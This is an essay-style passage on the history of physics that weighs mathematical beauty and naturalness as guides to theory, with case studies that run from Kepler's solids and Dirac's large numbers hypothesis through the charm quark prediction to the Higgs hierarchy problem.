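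Astronomers can now test Dirac's hypothesis by bouncing laser light off reflectors on the Moon, since the Moon's orbit would slowly widen if gravity weakened. *Solar System Experiments in the Search for Dark Energy and Dark Matter* (2025) gives the yearly change in G as −5.0 ± 9.6 parts in 10¹⁵. That is consistent with no change, and the uncertainty is more than 7,000 times smaller than the change Dirac expected.

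In 1961 the physicist Robert Dicke gave a more mundane explanation for the coincidence, and *Naturally Speaking* (2008) endorses it. Nobody can measure the age of the universe until stars have lived long enough to make the elements that living things need, and how long a star lives depends on how weak gravity is. Any physicist who compares the age of the universe with the ratio of forces will therefore find that both are very large, even if G never changes.

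### Beauty against experiment

In *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature*, an essay for Scientific American, Dirac (1963) argued that physicists should care more about the beauty of their equations than about their agreement with experiment. His evidence was a story he had heard from Schrödinger. Before the equation that made him famous, Schrödinger had found a more beautiful one that respected relativity. He applied it to hydrogen, got the wrong answer, and dropped the work for months. Then he noticed that a rougher version without relativity fit the data, and published that. The first equation had failed because it left out the electron's spin, which Schrödinger didn't know about. Dirac concluded that with more confidence Schrödinger could have published the better equation months earlier, and that when a beautiful theory disagrees with experiment, the discrepancy may come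 from some minor feature that later work will clear up.

The story doesn't quite support the moral. Schrödinger's relativistic equation predicted a fine splitting of one of hydrogen's energy levels that was more than twice the measured value, and the measurements were right. Physicists replaced it with Dirac's equation as the description of the electron, rather than adding a small correction, and used the older equation for particles without spin. Schrödinger would have done well to publish his equation and keep working on it, but he would have been wrong to believe that it correctly described the electron.

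The theory of the weak force is a much better case for Dirac. This force causes beta decay, a common kind of radioactivity, and in the 1950s physicists could write it in five mathematical forms. Experiments on different decays seemed to favour different forms. In 1957 and 1958 George Sudarshan and Robert Marshak, and separately Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, proposed that one combination of two of the forms governs every weak decay. Several experiments contradicted this proposal. A 1953 measurement on radioactive helium favoured a different form. Experimenters had also looked for short-lived particles called pions decaying into electrons and had found none. This should happen about once in 8,000 decays. Sudarshan and Marshak listed four such results and said someone should redo the experiments. Feynman and Gell-Mann argued that the helium result was probably wrong.

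New measurements soon reversed the helium result, and physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva found the missing pion decays in 1958. The theorists had committed themselves in print beforehand, so hindsight can't explain their confidence. But they had more than beauty to go on. They used the strength of the force measured in beta decay to calculate the lifetime of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, and came within about 2% of the measured value. No single form of the force fit all the experiments, either, so anyone who believed in one law for all weak decays had to decide which data to reject.

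In the helium case the beautiful theory was right and the experiment was wrong, while in Schrödinger's case the reverse was true. The two situations must have looked rather similar to the physicists involved. Dirac's advice is sensible if it means that one bad result shouldn't end work on a promising idea, but it gives no way to tell whether the theory or the experiment is wrong. Physicists settled both cases by further work, including better experiments in the case of the weak force.

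### Einstein before and after 1915

In a lecture at Oxford in 1933, Einstein said that nature is "the realisation of the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas" and that physicists could find its laws by purely mathematical construction. *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas* (Norton, 2000) shows that Einstein had once thought roughly the opposite. In January 1912 Max Abraham published a theory of gravity that extended Newton's equations from three-dimensional space to four-dimensional space-time in the most direct way, by adding a matching term for time. Its beauty and simplicity misled Einstein for two weeks. Then he saw that Abraham had let the speed of light vary, which contradicted the structure of space-time that the theory started from. He told a friend that Abraham had made the theory out of "nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty" and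 that it was completely untenable.

That summer Einstein began the hardest stretch of work on his own theory. His equations had to meet two physical requirements: they had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak, and they had to conserve energy. He also wanted them to have a mathematical property called general covariance, which means keeping the same form in any system of coordinates. In 1913 he thought he couldn't have both, so he published equations that met the physical requirements. He had wrongly assumed that space must be exactly flat where gravity is weak, and so had rejected equations that were very nearly right.

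In the autumn of 1915, Einstein discovered that his published equations failed in rotating coordinates. He lost faith in them and went back to the mathematically natural ones. Within weeks he had the final theory, which accounted for a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit without any adjustable number. Norton dates the reversal to that November, although Einstein did not state his full view of mathematics as a guide until 1933. He had learned to trust mathematics from experience. Neglecting it had delayed him by about three years and nearly lost him the credit to the mathematician David Hilbert, who was very close to finding the same equations.

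The theoretical physicist Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, calls the story of Einstein following beautiful mathematics a myth. He thinks that Einstein succeeded through physical insight, mainly the idea that one can't tell the effects of gravity from those of acceleration, and later invented the story to promote his search for a unified theory. Einstein's letters count against the claim that he invented it for that purpose, because he was already crediting the mathematics in November 1915, when he had no unified theory to promote. Smolin's claim about physical insight is stronger. Without the physical ideas, Einstein would not have known what sort of equations to look for, and Hilbert had the benefit of those ideas too. The historian van Dongen (2020), in *The Epistemic Virtues of the Virtuous Theorist*, sides with those who say that Einstein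 needed both the physics and the mathematics, which seems right.

On 4 November 1915, Einstein wrote that hardly anyone who understood general relativity could resist its charm. He didn't test the theory against Mercury's orbit until later that month. But the equations of 4 November weren't yet final, so he was partly admiring a version he soon had to correct.

At first Einstein still gave facts priority over mathematics. In 1918 Weyl sent him a theory that united gravity with electromagnetism. Einstein called it a stroke of genius but rejected it at once. In Weyl's theory a clock's rate depends on where it has been, so atoms of the same element with different histories would emit light at different frequencies. In fact they emit the same sharp frequencies.

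Einstein then spent some three decades on unified theories. He tried a fifth dimension, and space that twists instead of curving. According to van Dongen, he invariably greeted new equations as having "great logical simplicity" and then dropped them when they did not yield the particles he wanted. He made these aesthetic judgements before the test, and they were wrong. His work on twisted space, which he called distant parallelism, took up most of three years from 1928 and produced almost a dozen papers, according to *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019). One difficulty was that simplicity didn't narrow the choice enough, and *Field equations in teleparallel spacetime* describes how he ended up with many admissible equations.

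The main difference between Einstein's later work and general relativity is that he now had little besides mathematical taste to guide him. Smolin points out that he had no new physical principle to start from, and he paid little attention to the experiments that were guiding other physicists towards quantum theory. His taste had also become more mathematical since 1915, but that can't be the whole explanation for his later failure, since mathematical taste had served him well in the last weeks of his work on general relativity. Norton concludes more cautiously that we can't tell from one success whether a method is good or is flawed and got lucky once.

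### Kepler's solids and Kepler's ellipses

Johannes Kepler had a similar pair of experiences three centuries earlier, but the theory he loved was false and the one that offended people was true. In 1596 astronomers knew of six planets, and Kepler wanted to know why there were six and what set their distances from the Sun. There are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube, whose faces are all the same regular polygon. Six planets have five gaps between them, and Kepler proposed that one solid fits into each gap, with its corners touching the outer planet's sphere and its faces touching the inner planet's sphere. He made each sphere thick enough to span the planet's nearest and farthest distances from the Sun.

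We can check the proposal with modern distances. The middle column below gives the ratio that geometry requires between the two spheres. The last column gives the outer planet's nearest distance from the Sun divided by the inner planet's farthest.

| Gap and solid | Ratio from geometry | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn–Jupiter, cube | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Jupiter–Mars, tetrahedron | 3.00 | 2.97 |
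| Mars–Earth, dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Earth–Venus, icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Venus–Mercury, octahedron | 1.73 | 1.54 |

Kepler proposed that the five Platonic solids, nested one inside another, set the spacing of the planets' orbits. The fit is surprisingly good for a theory that is completely false. Kepler had no adjustable numbers and could choose only the order of the solids. Because two pairs of solids have matching ratios of inner to outer sphere, only 30 orders give different predictions. The theory was elegant and accounted for both the number of planets and their spacing, and Kepler was convinced of it before he had good data.

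Kepler went to work with the astronomer Tycho Brahe partly to get better data for it, but Brahe's observations of Mars led him to abandon circular orbits. His best circular orbit missed some of the observations by 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Earlier astronomers would have accepted that, but Kepler knew that Brahe didn't make errors so large. After several other attempts he arrived at an ellipse, which he published in 1609. His friend, the astronomer David Fabricius, objected that the ellipse destroyed the circularity and uniformity of the heavenly motions and seemed more absurd the more he thought about it. Galileo never adopted the ellipse. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, therefore treats Kepler's ellipses as the real break with astronomers' taste, and says that Copernicus, who had put the Sun at the centre, was returning to older principles.

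Accurate predictions won astronomers over to Kepler's elliptical orbits. In 1631, after Kepler's death, Pierre Gassendi saw Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler's tables had given. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his law of gravity, and few people today would call them ugly. Kepler never gave up the solids, and published a second edition of his book on them in 1621. Newton's laws undermined the solids by allowing a planet at any distance from the Sun, and in 1781 William Herschel found a seventh planet, which Kepler's scheme had no solid to accommodate.

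### Vortex atoms and the decay of the proton

The vortex theory of the atom had almost no data to support it. In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that a whirling ring, like a smoke ring, would last for ever in a fluid without friction. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms are such rings in the ether, the invisible fluid that physicists then believed filled all space. This would explain why atoms are permanent. It would also explain why there are different elements, since a ring can be knotted in different ways, and why each element gives off its own colours of light, since each knot vibrates in its own way. The theory assumed only the fluid and the laws of motion. James Clerk Maxwell admitted that the mathematical difficulties were enormous, but wrote that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

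Nobody overcame the difficulties in Kelvin's theory that atoms were vortex rings in the ether. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait spent years making tables of knots, but no one could calculate the properties of a single element, so experiments had no sharp prediction to refute. Kelvin lost confidence around 1890, largely because he could not show that the rings were stable. The discovery of the electron and the decline of the ether then ended the theory. Tait's tables became an early part of the mathematical theory of knots, which continued after physicists abandoned vortex atoms.

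The unified theory of Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow was much better connected to the facts. The Standard Model, the tested theory of the known particles and of every force but gravity, has a separate symmetry for each of three basic forces. In 1974 Georgi and Glashow fitted all three into a single larger symmetry called SU(5), the smallest that would do. It puts several particles that had seemed unrelated into one family. One family of five contains an electron, a neutrino and three versions of an antiquark, and the symmetry makes their electric charges add up to zero. The electron has charge −1 and the neutrino has none, so if q is the antiquark's charge,

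3q − 1 + 0 = 0

and q must be 1/3. This explains why quarks have charges in thirds, and also why the charges of the proton and the electron cancel exactly, which the Standard Model by itself does not explain so directly. Many physicists thought that this was too good to be wrong.

If quarks and electrons belong to one family, they can turn into each other, so protons must eventually decay. By the early 1980s theorists expected an average lifetime of around 10³⁰ years, and at most 10³¹. Experimenters could test this by watching many protons at once. A thousand tonnes of water contains about 3 × 10³² protons, so a lifetime of 10³⁰ years would mean some 300 decays a year. Experimenters filled a salt mine in Ohio with several thousand tonnes of water and saw no convincing decays. By 1983 they had a lower limit of 6.5 × 10³¹ years for the decay that the theory made most likely. In 2020 the Super-Kamiokande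 experiment in Japan raised the limit to 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, more than 2,000 times the top of the predicted range.

Glashow (2019), in *Long Lost Love*, a review of Hossenfelder's book, adds that the strengths of the three forces do not converge at a single energy as they should. He notes that supersymmetry could have fixed both faults. He still believes in beauty as a guide. In 1964 he and James Bjorken proposed a fourth quark because nature would be more beautiful with one, and experimenters found it ten years later. Like Dirac and Einstein, he has been both right and wrong when guided by beauty.

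SU(5) still led physicists to build large underground detectors to look for proton decay. With these and their successors, they observed neutrinos from an exploding star in 1987 and showed in 1998 that neutrinos have mass. Duerr and Fischer's view of research as an investment would lead us to hope for such results. The theory was worth pursuing even though those who believed it were wrong.

### Theories that physicists found ugly

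Quantum mechanics repelled some of the physicists who knew it best. Werner Heisenberg published the first version in 1925, using arrays of numbers that he had fitted closely to measurements of the light from atoms. That December Einstein called it "a true witches' multiplication table", a remark van Dongen quotes. Schrödinger, who developed a second version, wrote that Heisenberg's methods had discouraged him, if not repelled him. Heisenberg told a colleague that the more he thought about the physical part of Schrödinger's theory, the more repulsive he found it. Yet Schrödinger showed in 1926 that the two versions were mathematically equivalent, so each man had been repelled by a theory as correct as his own.

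Their judgements must have concerned the notation and accompanying pictures, because the predictions were identical. Experiments settled the matter, and aesthetic opinion later came to agree. Norton notes that the theory looked much better after mathematicians had done considerable further work to give it its natural form.

Dirac made a similar mistake in the 1963 essay in which he recommended beauty. When physicists calculated how electrons interact with light, they got infinite answers, and they had developed a procedure called renormalization to remove the infinities. The results agreed with experiment to many decimal places, but Dirac thought the procedure so illogical that he called the agreement a fluke and suspected renormalization would not survive. Physicists have since used it throughout the Standard Model and understand much better why it works. Theory and experiment now agree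 on the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion. Dirac's distaste for renormalization misled him, though it was at least as strong as his enthusiasm for the positron had been.

Most physicists have never come to find the Standard Model beautiful, even after fifty years of success, so success doesn't always make a theory beautiful in retrospect. The model contains about two dozen numbers that experimenters have to measure because no one can derive them. Hossenfelder wrote that she had yet to find anyone who liked it, and Glashow replied that he did, very much. People who call it ugly mostly mean that it isn't simple, because it has too many parameters. But Smolin says that it rests on a few simple physical ideas, mainly about symmetry, and described that way it sounds quite elegant.

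### The cases nobody tells

These theories are all famous, so they include almost no ugly ones that turned out to be false. Norton suspects a selection effect among the true theories as well. Physicists may discover only the laws that happen to have a simple form in the mathematics they already know. If so, textbooks would be full of simple laws even if most of nature's laws were complicated.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a single success or failure, and the choice can make Dirac's or Einstein's record look good or bad. Dirac's 1928 equation led him to predict the positron and also the antiproton, which physicists produced in 1955. These could count as one success for his sense of beauty or two. Einstein's unified theories could count as one thirty-year failure or a dozen separate ones.

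The most serious problem is that the beautiful theories that succeeded also had to agree with well-tested physics. Dirac's equation had to fit both relativity and quantum mechanics, and general relativity had to reduce to Newton's theory. The large numbers hypothesis and the nested solids, which failed, rested on a few numerical coincidences. Beauty may be a more reliable guide when tested physics tightly constrains a theory, although SU(5) incorporated the whole Standard Model and still failed. But if such theories are likely to be true because of their connection to tested physics, their beauty may not be further evidence for them.

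To separate the effect of beauty from that of evidence, we would need pairs of rival theories with equal evidence and unequal beauty. General relativity and one of its rivals may have been such a pair. Several of Einstein's contemporaries tried the more straightforward approach of describing gravity within special relativity, which according to Smolin was consistent with all the data until astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919. Mercury's orbit already favoured Einstein, but most astronomers expected to find an ordinary explanation for it. In those years, a physicist choosing by simplicity might well have picked the rival, while one choosing by elegance would probably have picked Einstein's theory and been right. We would need many more such pairs to show that this was more than luck.

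## Naturalness in particle physics up to the charm quark

Naturalness is easier to test than beauty, partly because it yields numbers. When physicists apply it to a particular measurement, they get an energy by which something new should appear, and experimenters can check. Defenders of naturalness usually cite three cases, involving the electron, the pions and the kaons. All three fit what naturalness would lead us to expect, but the kaon case is the only one in which someone made the argument before the discovery.

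### Quantum corrections and cutoffs

An electron has an electric field, and the field contains energy. Energy and mass are equivalent, so the field adds to the electron's mass. Quantum theory adds more, because pairs of particles constantly appear around the electron and vanish again, too briefly for anyone to detect them directly. Physicists call these virtual particles, and they call the resulting change in a mass or other quantity a quantum correction. The mass that experimenters measure is a sum:

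measured mass = starting mass + quantum corrections

Nobody can measure the two parts separately.

To calculate a correction, physicists add up the effects of virtual particles of every energy. The total is often infinite, but no one knows whether the theory holds at unlimited energies. Physicists therefore stop the sum at a maximum energy, called the cutoff and written Λ. Higher energies correspond to shorter distances, so a cutoff also sets a shortest distance. Physicists call a theory with such a limit an effective field theory. Williams, in *Naturalness, the Autonomy of Scales, and the 125 GeV Higgs*, compares such a theory to the theory of ocean waves, which treats water as a continuous fluid and works very well but would fail at the scale of atoms.

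Some corrections hardly depend on the cutoff, while others grow with its square. *Naturally Speaking* explains the second kind with an analogy. If a slow particle is put into a box of very hot gas, collisions soon give it about as much energy as the gas particles have. Similarly, virtual particles push the mass of certain light particles up towards the cutoff. If such a particle is nevertheless light, either the starting mass and the corrections almost exactly cancel, or the theory stops being right at a fairly low energy, where new particles change the calculation. Physicists who rely on naturalness expect the second. To find the energy at which the theory should fail, they raise the cutoff until the correction is as large as the measured quantity.

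Williams points out that the problem is more than an artefact of the cutoff, which physicists choose themselves. Some methods of calculation never involve the square of the cutoff, but if there is an unknown heavy particle of mass M, they still give a correction that grows with M². Craig (2022), in *Naturalness*, similarly treats the cutoff as a rough stand-in for the parts of the theory that are still missing.

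The examples below give both masses and energies in electronvolts, as particle physicists do. An electron weighs about 0.5 MeV (million electronvolts) and a proton 938 MeV, or a little under 1 GeV (billion electronvolts).

### What physicists mean by natural

In lectures in 1979, Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a number in a theory may be very small only if setting it to zero would make the theory more symmetric. The electron's mass meets this condition. If it were zero, electrons that spin clockwise about their direction of motion and those that spin anticlockwise would be separate kinds, and electromagnetism would never turn one into the other. Quantum corrections don't normally break a symmetry like this, so a massless electron would stay massless. Any correction must therefore be proportional to the mass itself, so a small mass gets only a small correction. This criterion, called technical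 naturalness, is less strict than Dirac's view, which allowed no unexplained small numbers at all.

Williams prefers a second meaning, that what happens at low energies should not depend sensitively on the details at much higher ones. In his example of what this rules out, a theory with a spinless particle has its parameters fixed at the enormous energy where gravity becomes strong. Changing the twentieth decimal place of a value there can change the corresponding value at an energy 10¹⁴ times lower by a factor of 10⁸. Most of physics isn't this sensitive, although *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* names chaotic systems as a clear exception. A billiard ball's path doesn't depend on small changes to its atoms, and there is a theorem that heavy particles usually have little effect on light ones. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, replies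 that this theorem does not establish naturalness. The sensitivity Williams objects to concerns what would happen if someone changed the laws of nature at high energies, which nobody can do.

The third meaning is the absence of fine-tuning. A theory is fine-tuned if we must set its parameters very precisely to match what we observe. Williams thinks this is the weakest version, because a physicist can reply that the parameters are whatever they need to be.

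The three meanings usually agree, but not always. A proton is about 10¹⁹ times lighter than the mass at which gravity becomes strong, and this ratio was one of the numbers behind Dirac's large numbers hypothesis. Physicists now explain it by the strong force, which binds quarks into protons. The strength of this force changes very slowly with energy, so if it starts at an ordinary value at very high energies, the energy must fall enormously before the force is strong enough to bind quarks. The explanation needs no delicate adjustment, and Craig calls it a triumph for naturalness, adding that Dirac had asked a good question but given it a spectacularly wrong answer. But Williams says that symmetry plays no essential part in the explanation, so if 't Hooft's rule were the definition of naturalness, the proton's mass would be unnatural. The fine-tuning version can also apply where the others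 don't. Many physicists find the extraordinarily orderly state of the early universe suspiciously special, but that state has nothing to do with how high and low energies are related.

Fischer (2023), in *Naturalness and the Forward-Looking Justification of Scientific Principles*, observes that physicists often use the different versions of naturalness interchangeably. This makes the record harder to interpret, because a success for one version can be counted as support for another.

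### The electron and the positron

Even before quantum theory, the electron's mass was a puzzle. If the electron is a tiny charged ball, the energy in its field grows as the ball shrinks. Below a radius of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, several times that of a proton, the field alone would contain more energy than the whole electron. Quantum mechanics at first made this worse. With electrons but no positrons, the correction is roughly

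Δm ≈ αΛ²/m

where m is the electron's mass and α, about 1/137, measures the strength of electromagnetism. This is as large as the mass itself once the cutoff reaches about 6 MeV.

The positron, which Dirac had predicted on other grounds, changes the calculation. When a virtual pair appears near an electron, the electron can annihilate with the pair's positron, and the pair's electron carries on in its place. In the 1930s the physicist Victor Weisskopf found that the contributions from electrons and positrons cancel almost completely and leave

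Δm ≈ (3α/2π) m ln(Λ/m)

The correction is now proportional to m, as 't Hooft's rule requires, and it grows only with the logarithm of the cutoff. The table gives its size as a multiple or a percentage of the electron's mass. (The middle column ignores numerical factors close to 1.)

| Cutoff | Correction without positrons | Correction with positrons |
|---|---|---|
| 6 MeV | 1 times the mass | 0.9% |
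| 1 GeV | 28,000 times | 2.6% |
| 10¹⁹ GeV | 3 × 10⁴² times | 18% |

Positrons make it unnecessary for the starting mass to cancel the correction. Without them, the cancellation would have to be accurate to more than forty decimal places if the theory applied up to the highest energy in the table.

The naturalness argument for the positron is an explanation after the fact. A physicist in 1925 who believed in naturalness and knew the later quantum formula could have predicted that something new must appear by about 6 MeV. The positron, at 0.5 MeV, would have confirmed this, but nobody made the prediction. Physicists already knew of the positron when Weisskopf did the calculation, and *Naturally Speaking* credits a much later physicist, Hitoshi Murayama, with first suggesting the electron as a parallel to the Higgs boson.

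### The pions and the rho meson

In 1939, Weisskopf repeated the calculation for a charged particle without spin. No symmetry protects the mass of such a particle, and he found nothing to cancel the large correction. He suggested that a theory of spinless particles must involve "new features" at the energy where the correction becomes as large as the mass. Craig notes that a modern physicist would recognise this as a naturalness argument.

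Physicists discovered the charged pion, a spinless particle, in 1947. It weighs 139.6 MeV, while its neutral partner weighs 135.0 MeV. The neutral pion has no charge and so escapes the large electromagnetic correction, which means that the difference between the two shows how large the correction is:

m(charged)² − m(neutral)² = (3α/4π) Λ²

The left side is about (35.5 MeV)². Solving for Λ gives 850 MeV, so if electromagnetism accounts for the difference, something new should appear near that energy. The rho meson, at 775 MeV, consists of the same kinds of quarks as the pion and is a sign that the pion has parts. A high-energy virtual particle interacts with those parts rather than with a single point charge, so the correction stops growing.

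Conversely, with a cutoff of 775 MeV, the formula predicts that charged pions are 3.8 MeV heavier than neutral ones. The measured difference is 4.6 MeV. The prediction is close for such a crude method, and it is good evidence that a cutoff can stand in for real particles.

It is weaker evidence that nature avoids cancellations, because a much heavier rho would have passed too. If we accept that nine-tenths of the correction cancels, which would not be remarkable, the limit rises from 850 to about 2,700 MeV.

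No one used the argument to find the rho either. *Implications of the Higgs Boson and the LHC for the MSSM* (2013) states that physicists did not predict its mass in this way, and Craig calls both the pion and the electron cases "post-dictions". Weisskopf deserves some credit because he had the general idea before anyone had seen a pion. Applied to a charged pion by itself, the formula above would have required something new by about 3,300 MeV. But he was warning about spinless particles in general, and he didn't say what the new features would be.

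### The kaons and the charm quark

A neutral kaon consists of a down quark and a strange antiquark, and its antiparticle consists of a strange quark and a down antiquark. The weak force, acting twice, can turn one into the other, so the particles experimenters observe are mixtures of the two, one long-lived and one short-lived. The masses of these mixtures differ by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵.

In the 1960s physicists knew of three quarks, the up, the down and the strange. With these three the calculated difference grows with the square of the cutoff:

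(M_long − M_short)/M = AΛ²

Here M is the kaon's mass, and A depends on the strength of the weak force and on how tightly the quarks are bound in the kaon. In 1968 Boris Ioffe and Evgeny Shabalin found that the cutoff had to be surprisingly low, about 3 GeV. Modern versions of the calculation differ in the numerical factors inside A. Craig also gets about 3 GeV, while *Naturally Speaking* gets 2 GeV.

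Maiani (2013) recalls in *The GIM Mechanism* that physicists had expected the strong force to reduce the troublesome contributions, but it didn't. Over the next two years they tried several repairs. One added new force-carrying particles to cancel the unwanted effects, but this approach soon turned out to need too many new particles.

In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a repair that worked. They added a fourth quark, called charm. Wherever an up quark contributes to the mixing of kaons, a charm quark contributes too, with the opposite sign. If the two quarks had the same mass they would cancel exactly. Since they don't, what is left is proportional to

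m_charm² − m_up²

and because the up quark is so light, the charm quark's mass takes the place of the cutoff. A limit on the cutoff therefore becomes a limit on the mass of a particular particle.

In a paper submitted in March 1974, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee did the calculation properly in the new unified theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces. They estimated the charm quark's mass at about 1.5 GeV or less. That November, two experimental teams announced a particle with a mass of 3.1 GeV, made of a charm quark and its antiquark. Quarks never appear alone, so their masses depend somewhat on how one defines them. By the usual definition, the charm quark's mass is between 1.2 and 1.3 GeV.

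Gaillard and Lee published their prediction before the discovery, but they weren't very sure of it. Gaillard (2002), in *Probing New Physics*, recalls that they worried about a figure as low as 1.5 GeV because experimenters seemed to have seen no sign of charm. They "rounded it off" to 2 GeV, until a reader of the draft insisted that they had really found 1.5. They restored the lower figure but added a second estimate, which accounted for the strong force and gave the safer value of 2 GeV. Gaillard also says that Arkady Vainshtein and a colleague in the Soviet Union had reached similar conclusions first.

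Other estimates were further off. *K(L) → 2μ, K(L) → 2γ, and Quark Masses in Gauge Models* (1974) used two kinds of kaon decay and put the charm quark at about 5 GeV. Gaillard and Lee's own calculation for one of those decays, into a pair of muons, gave only an upper limit of 9 GeV. *Comment on Calculations of the KL→μμ̄ Decay Rate in Gauge Theories* (1976), a follow-up to their work, concluded that this decay gives no useful limit and that the mass difference limits the charm quark's mass to "a few GeV". *Kaon and Charm Physics* warns against taking the accuracy of the 1.5 GeV figure too seriously. The prediction was right to within a factor of perhaps two or three, and the closer agreement was partly luck.

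### How much naturalness added

The idea of a fourth quark came from an appeal to beauty rather than from naturalness. Bjorken and Glashow found it beautiful in 1964 because it would match the quarks to the four known leptons (the electron, the muon and their two neutrinos). This argument gave no indication of the new quark's mass, and Maiani says that the lack of a mass scale prevented further progress.

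Naturalness seems to have motivated the 1970 proposal more than it did Gaillard and Lee's work, though accounts tend to treat only the latter as a naturalness argument. *Weak Interactions* (2012) reports that the low cutoff prompted the 1970 proposal. Maiani, who was there, recalls in *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) that the Ioffe–Shabalin problem had convinced the three physicists by January 1970 that they had to modify the theory of the weak force. So the best example of naturalness may be the 1968 calculation, which showed that something was missing from the theory below about 3 GeV six years before physicists found it, but not what it was.

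Even so, the three had other reasons for proposing a fourth quark. Maiani lists the match between quarks and leptons among the paper's basic motivations. The unified theory, when extended to the three known quarks, also predicted that neutral kaons should often decay into pairs of muons, which they almost never do. The fourth quark removed this conflict with experiment, whatever one thought about cutoffs.

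By 1974 naturalness played a smaller role. Once the theory included a charm quark, its mass was an unknown number in a formula, and Gaillard and Lee worked it out from a measurement, which is routine in physics. They had to assume that no accidental cancellation was hiding a much heavier quark. Williams considers this the naturalness step, and quotes their view that such a cancellation would be "purely fortuitous" unless some symmetry explained it. But they also had data against the most obvious kind of cancellation, in which the up and charm quarks have nearly equal masses. Gaillard explains that the decay of a kaon into two photons would then almost vanish as well, and experimenters saw that decay at its normal rate.

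The assumption could still have failed. Physicists later discovered a third family of quarks, which also contributes to the kaon mass difference. According to Gaillard, this "muddied the waters for a while", until it became clear that the very heavy top quark mixes too weakly with the lighter quarks to matter here. If the mixing had been stronger, the same reasoning would have given the wrong mass for the charm quark.

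Naturalness therefore helped research by giving physicists a rough energy to search and a reason to return to an elegant idea that had led nowhere for several years. The 1970 paper suggested that charmed particles might weigh, say, 2 GeV, and explained that experimenters could have missed them because they decay quickly and in many ways. The lightest one weighs 1.87 GeV.

### Counting the successes

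Craig writes of "the abundant past validation of naturalness", but Hossenfelder concludes that arguments from naturalness are aesthetic criteria "with little historical evidence of being useful". Both discuss largely the same cases, which the table lists along with two others.

| Case | New physics expected by | What physicists found | When they made the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron | about 6 MeV | positron, 0.5 MeV | afterwards |
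| Pions | 850 MeV | rho meson, 775 MeV | afterwards |
| Kaons | 2–3 GeV | charm quark, 1.2–1.3 GeV | before |
| Weak force | 300 GeV | W and Z bosons, 80 and 91 GeV | before, but with other evidence |
| Energy of empty space | 0.003 eV | nothing of the kind | after the theory had worked at far higher energies |

Gaillard describes the fourth case, in which corrections in the old theory of the weak force pointed to a cutoff of about 300 GeV. This helped persuade physicists to build the colliders that found the W and Z bosons. It is hard to give naturalness much credit for the discovery, because the old theory broke down outright at around 600 GeV whether or not one objects to cancellations, and physicists had tested the unified theory that contains the two bosons before they were found.

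The naturalness argument clearly fails in the last case. By the same reasoning, the tiny energy of empty space implies that ordinary particle physics should go wrong at about 0.003 electronvolts, less than the energy of a photon of visible light. But ordinary particle physics works well at that energy and at energies many billions of times higher.

The record on prediction favours Hossenfelder, who knows of only one prediction made from naturalness, the charm quark. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics*, which defends the principle, also separates charm from the successes recognised only afterwards. Craig refers to a "handful" of successful predictions but works through only charm.

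Craig can fairly answer that explanations after the fact are still some evidence. If nature often relied on precise cancellations, we would expect to find some among the particles we already know. Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice wrote in 1988 that no such cancellation was known between a correction that grows with the square of the cutoff and effects from shorter distances. Their claim is better evidence than three selected examples because it covers every case then known, and a single counterexample would have refuted it.

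There are few independent cases, though. Craig points out that every particle of the electron's type has the same protection as the electron. Nine such particles have electric charge (the electron, its two heavier relatives and six quarks), but because a single symmetry protects them all, they are closer to one success than nine. Hossenfelder objects more sharply that a mass with this protection stays small whether or not the deeper theory behind it needs fine-tuning. We therefore can't learn from these nine masses whether nature avoids fine-tuning.

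Spinless particles are a better test, since they have no such protection unless a theory adds a special symmetry. The Higgs boson is spinless, and when physicists began to worry about its mass in the 1970s, they had never observed an elementary particle without spin. The closest precedent was the pion, which had turned out to be made of quarks.

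## The Higgs mass, the Large Hadron Collider and the dispute over naturalness

In 2012 physicists at the Large Hadron Collider discovered the Higgs boson, which has a mass of 125 GeV. No known symmetry protects that mass, so physicists who trusted naturalness had reason to expect more new particles at similar energies. Many hoped the collider would find them, but it has found none so far. This was the clearest test of naturalness since the charm quark, but physicists disagree about how much the result counts against it, and some think the argument from naturalness never made sense.

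### The hierarchy problem

The hierarchy problem is the question why the Higgs boson is so light. In the Standard Model its mass depends on a number written μ², which experiments put at roughly −(100 GeV)². Like the electron's mass, this number is a starting value plus quantum corrections. The largest correction comes from the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, gives the formula:

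measured μ² = starting μ² − (3y²/8π²)Λ² + smaller corrections

Here Λ is the cutoff, the highest energy at which the theory holds, and y, which is about 1, measures how strongly the top quark interacts with the Higgs boson. The table shows how fast this correction grows.

| Energy up to which the Standard Model holds | Top-quark correction, as a multiple of the measured μ² |
|---|---|
| 500 GeV | 1 |
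| 1,000 GeV (1 TeV) | 4 |
| 10 TeV | 380 |
| 10¹⁸ GeV | 4 × 10³⁰ |

Gravity becomes strong at roughly the energy in the last row. If the Standard Model holds up to that energy, the starting value has to cancel the correction to about thirty decimal places. If such cancellations don't occur in nature, new physics should appear not far above 500 GeV.

Leonard Susskind set out the problem in 1979. He and Savas Dimopoulos wrote that "at present divine intervention is the only available explanation" for such a precise cancellation, and they proposed theories with no elementary Higgs boson. Wells (2025), in *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems*, quotes a widely used 1990s textbook by Peskin and Daniel Schroeder, which suggests that the problem may explain why nature seems to have no elementary particles without spin. The Higgs boson appears to be such a particle, so unless it turns out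 to have parts, the most direct conclusion physicists drew from naturalness was wrong. Kenneth Wilson, whose ideas Susskind had used, disowned the argument in 2004 and said that some numbers are just unexpectedly small.

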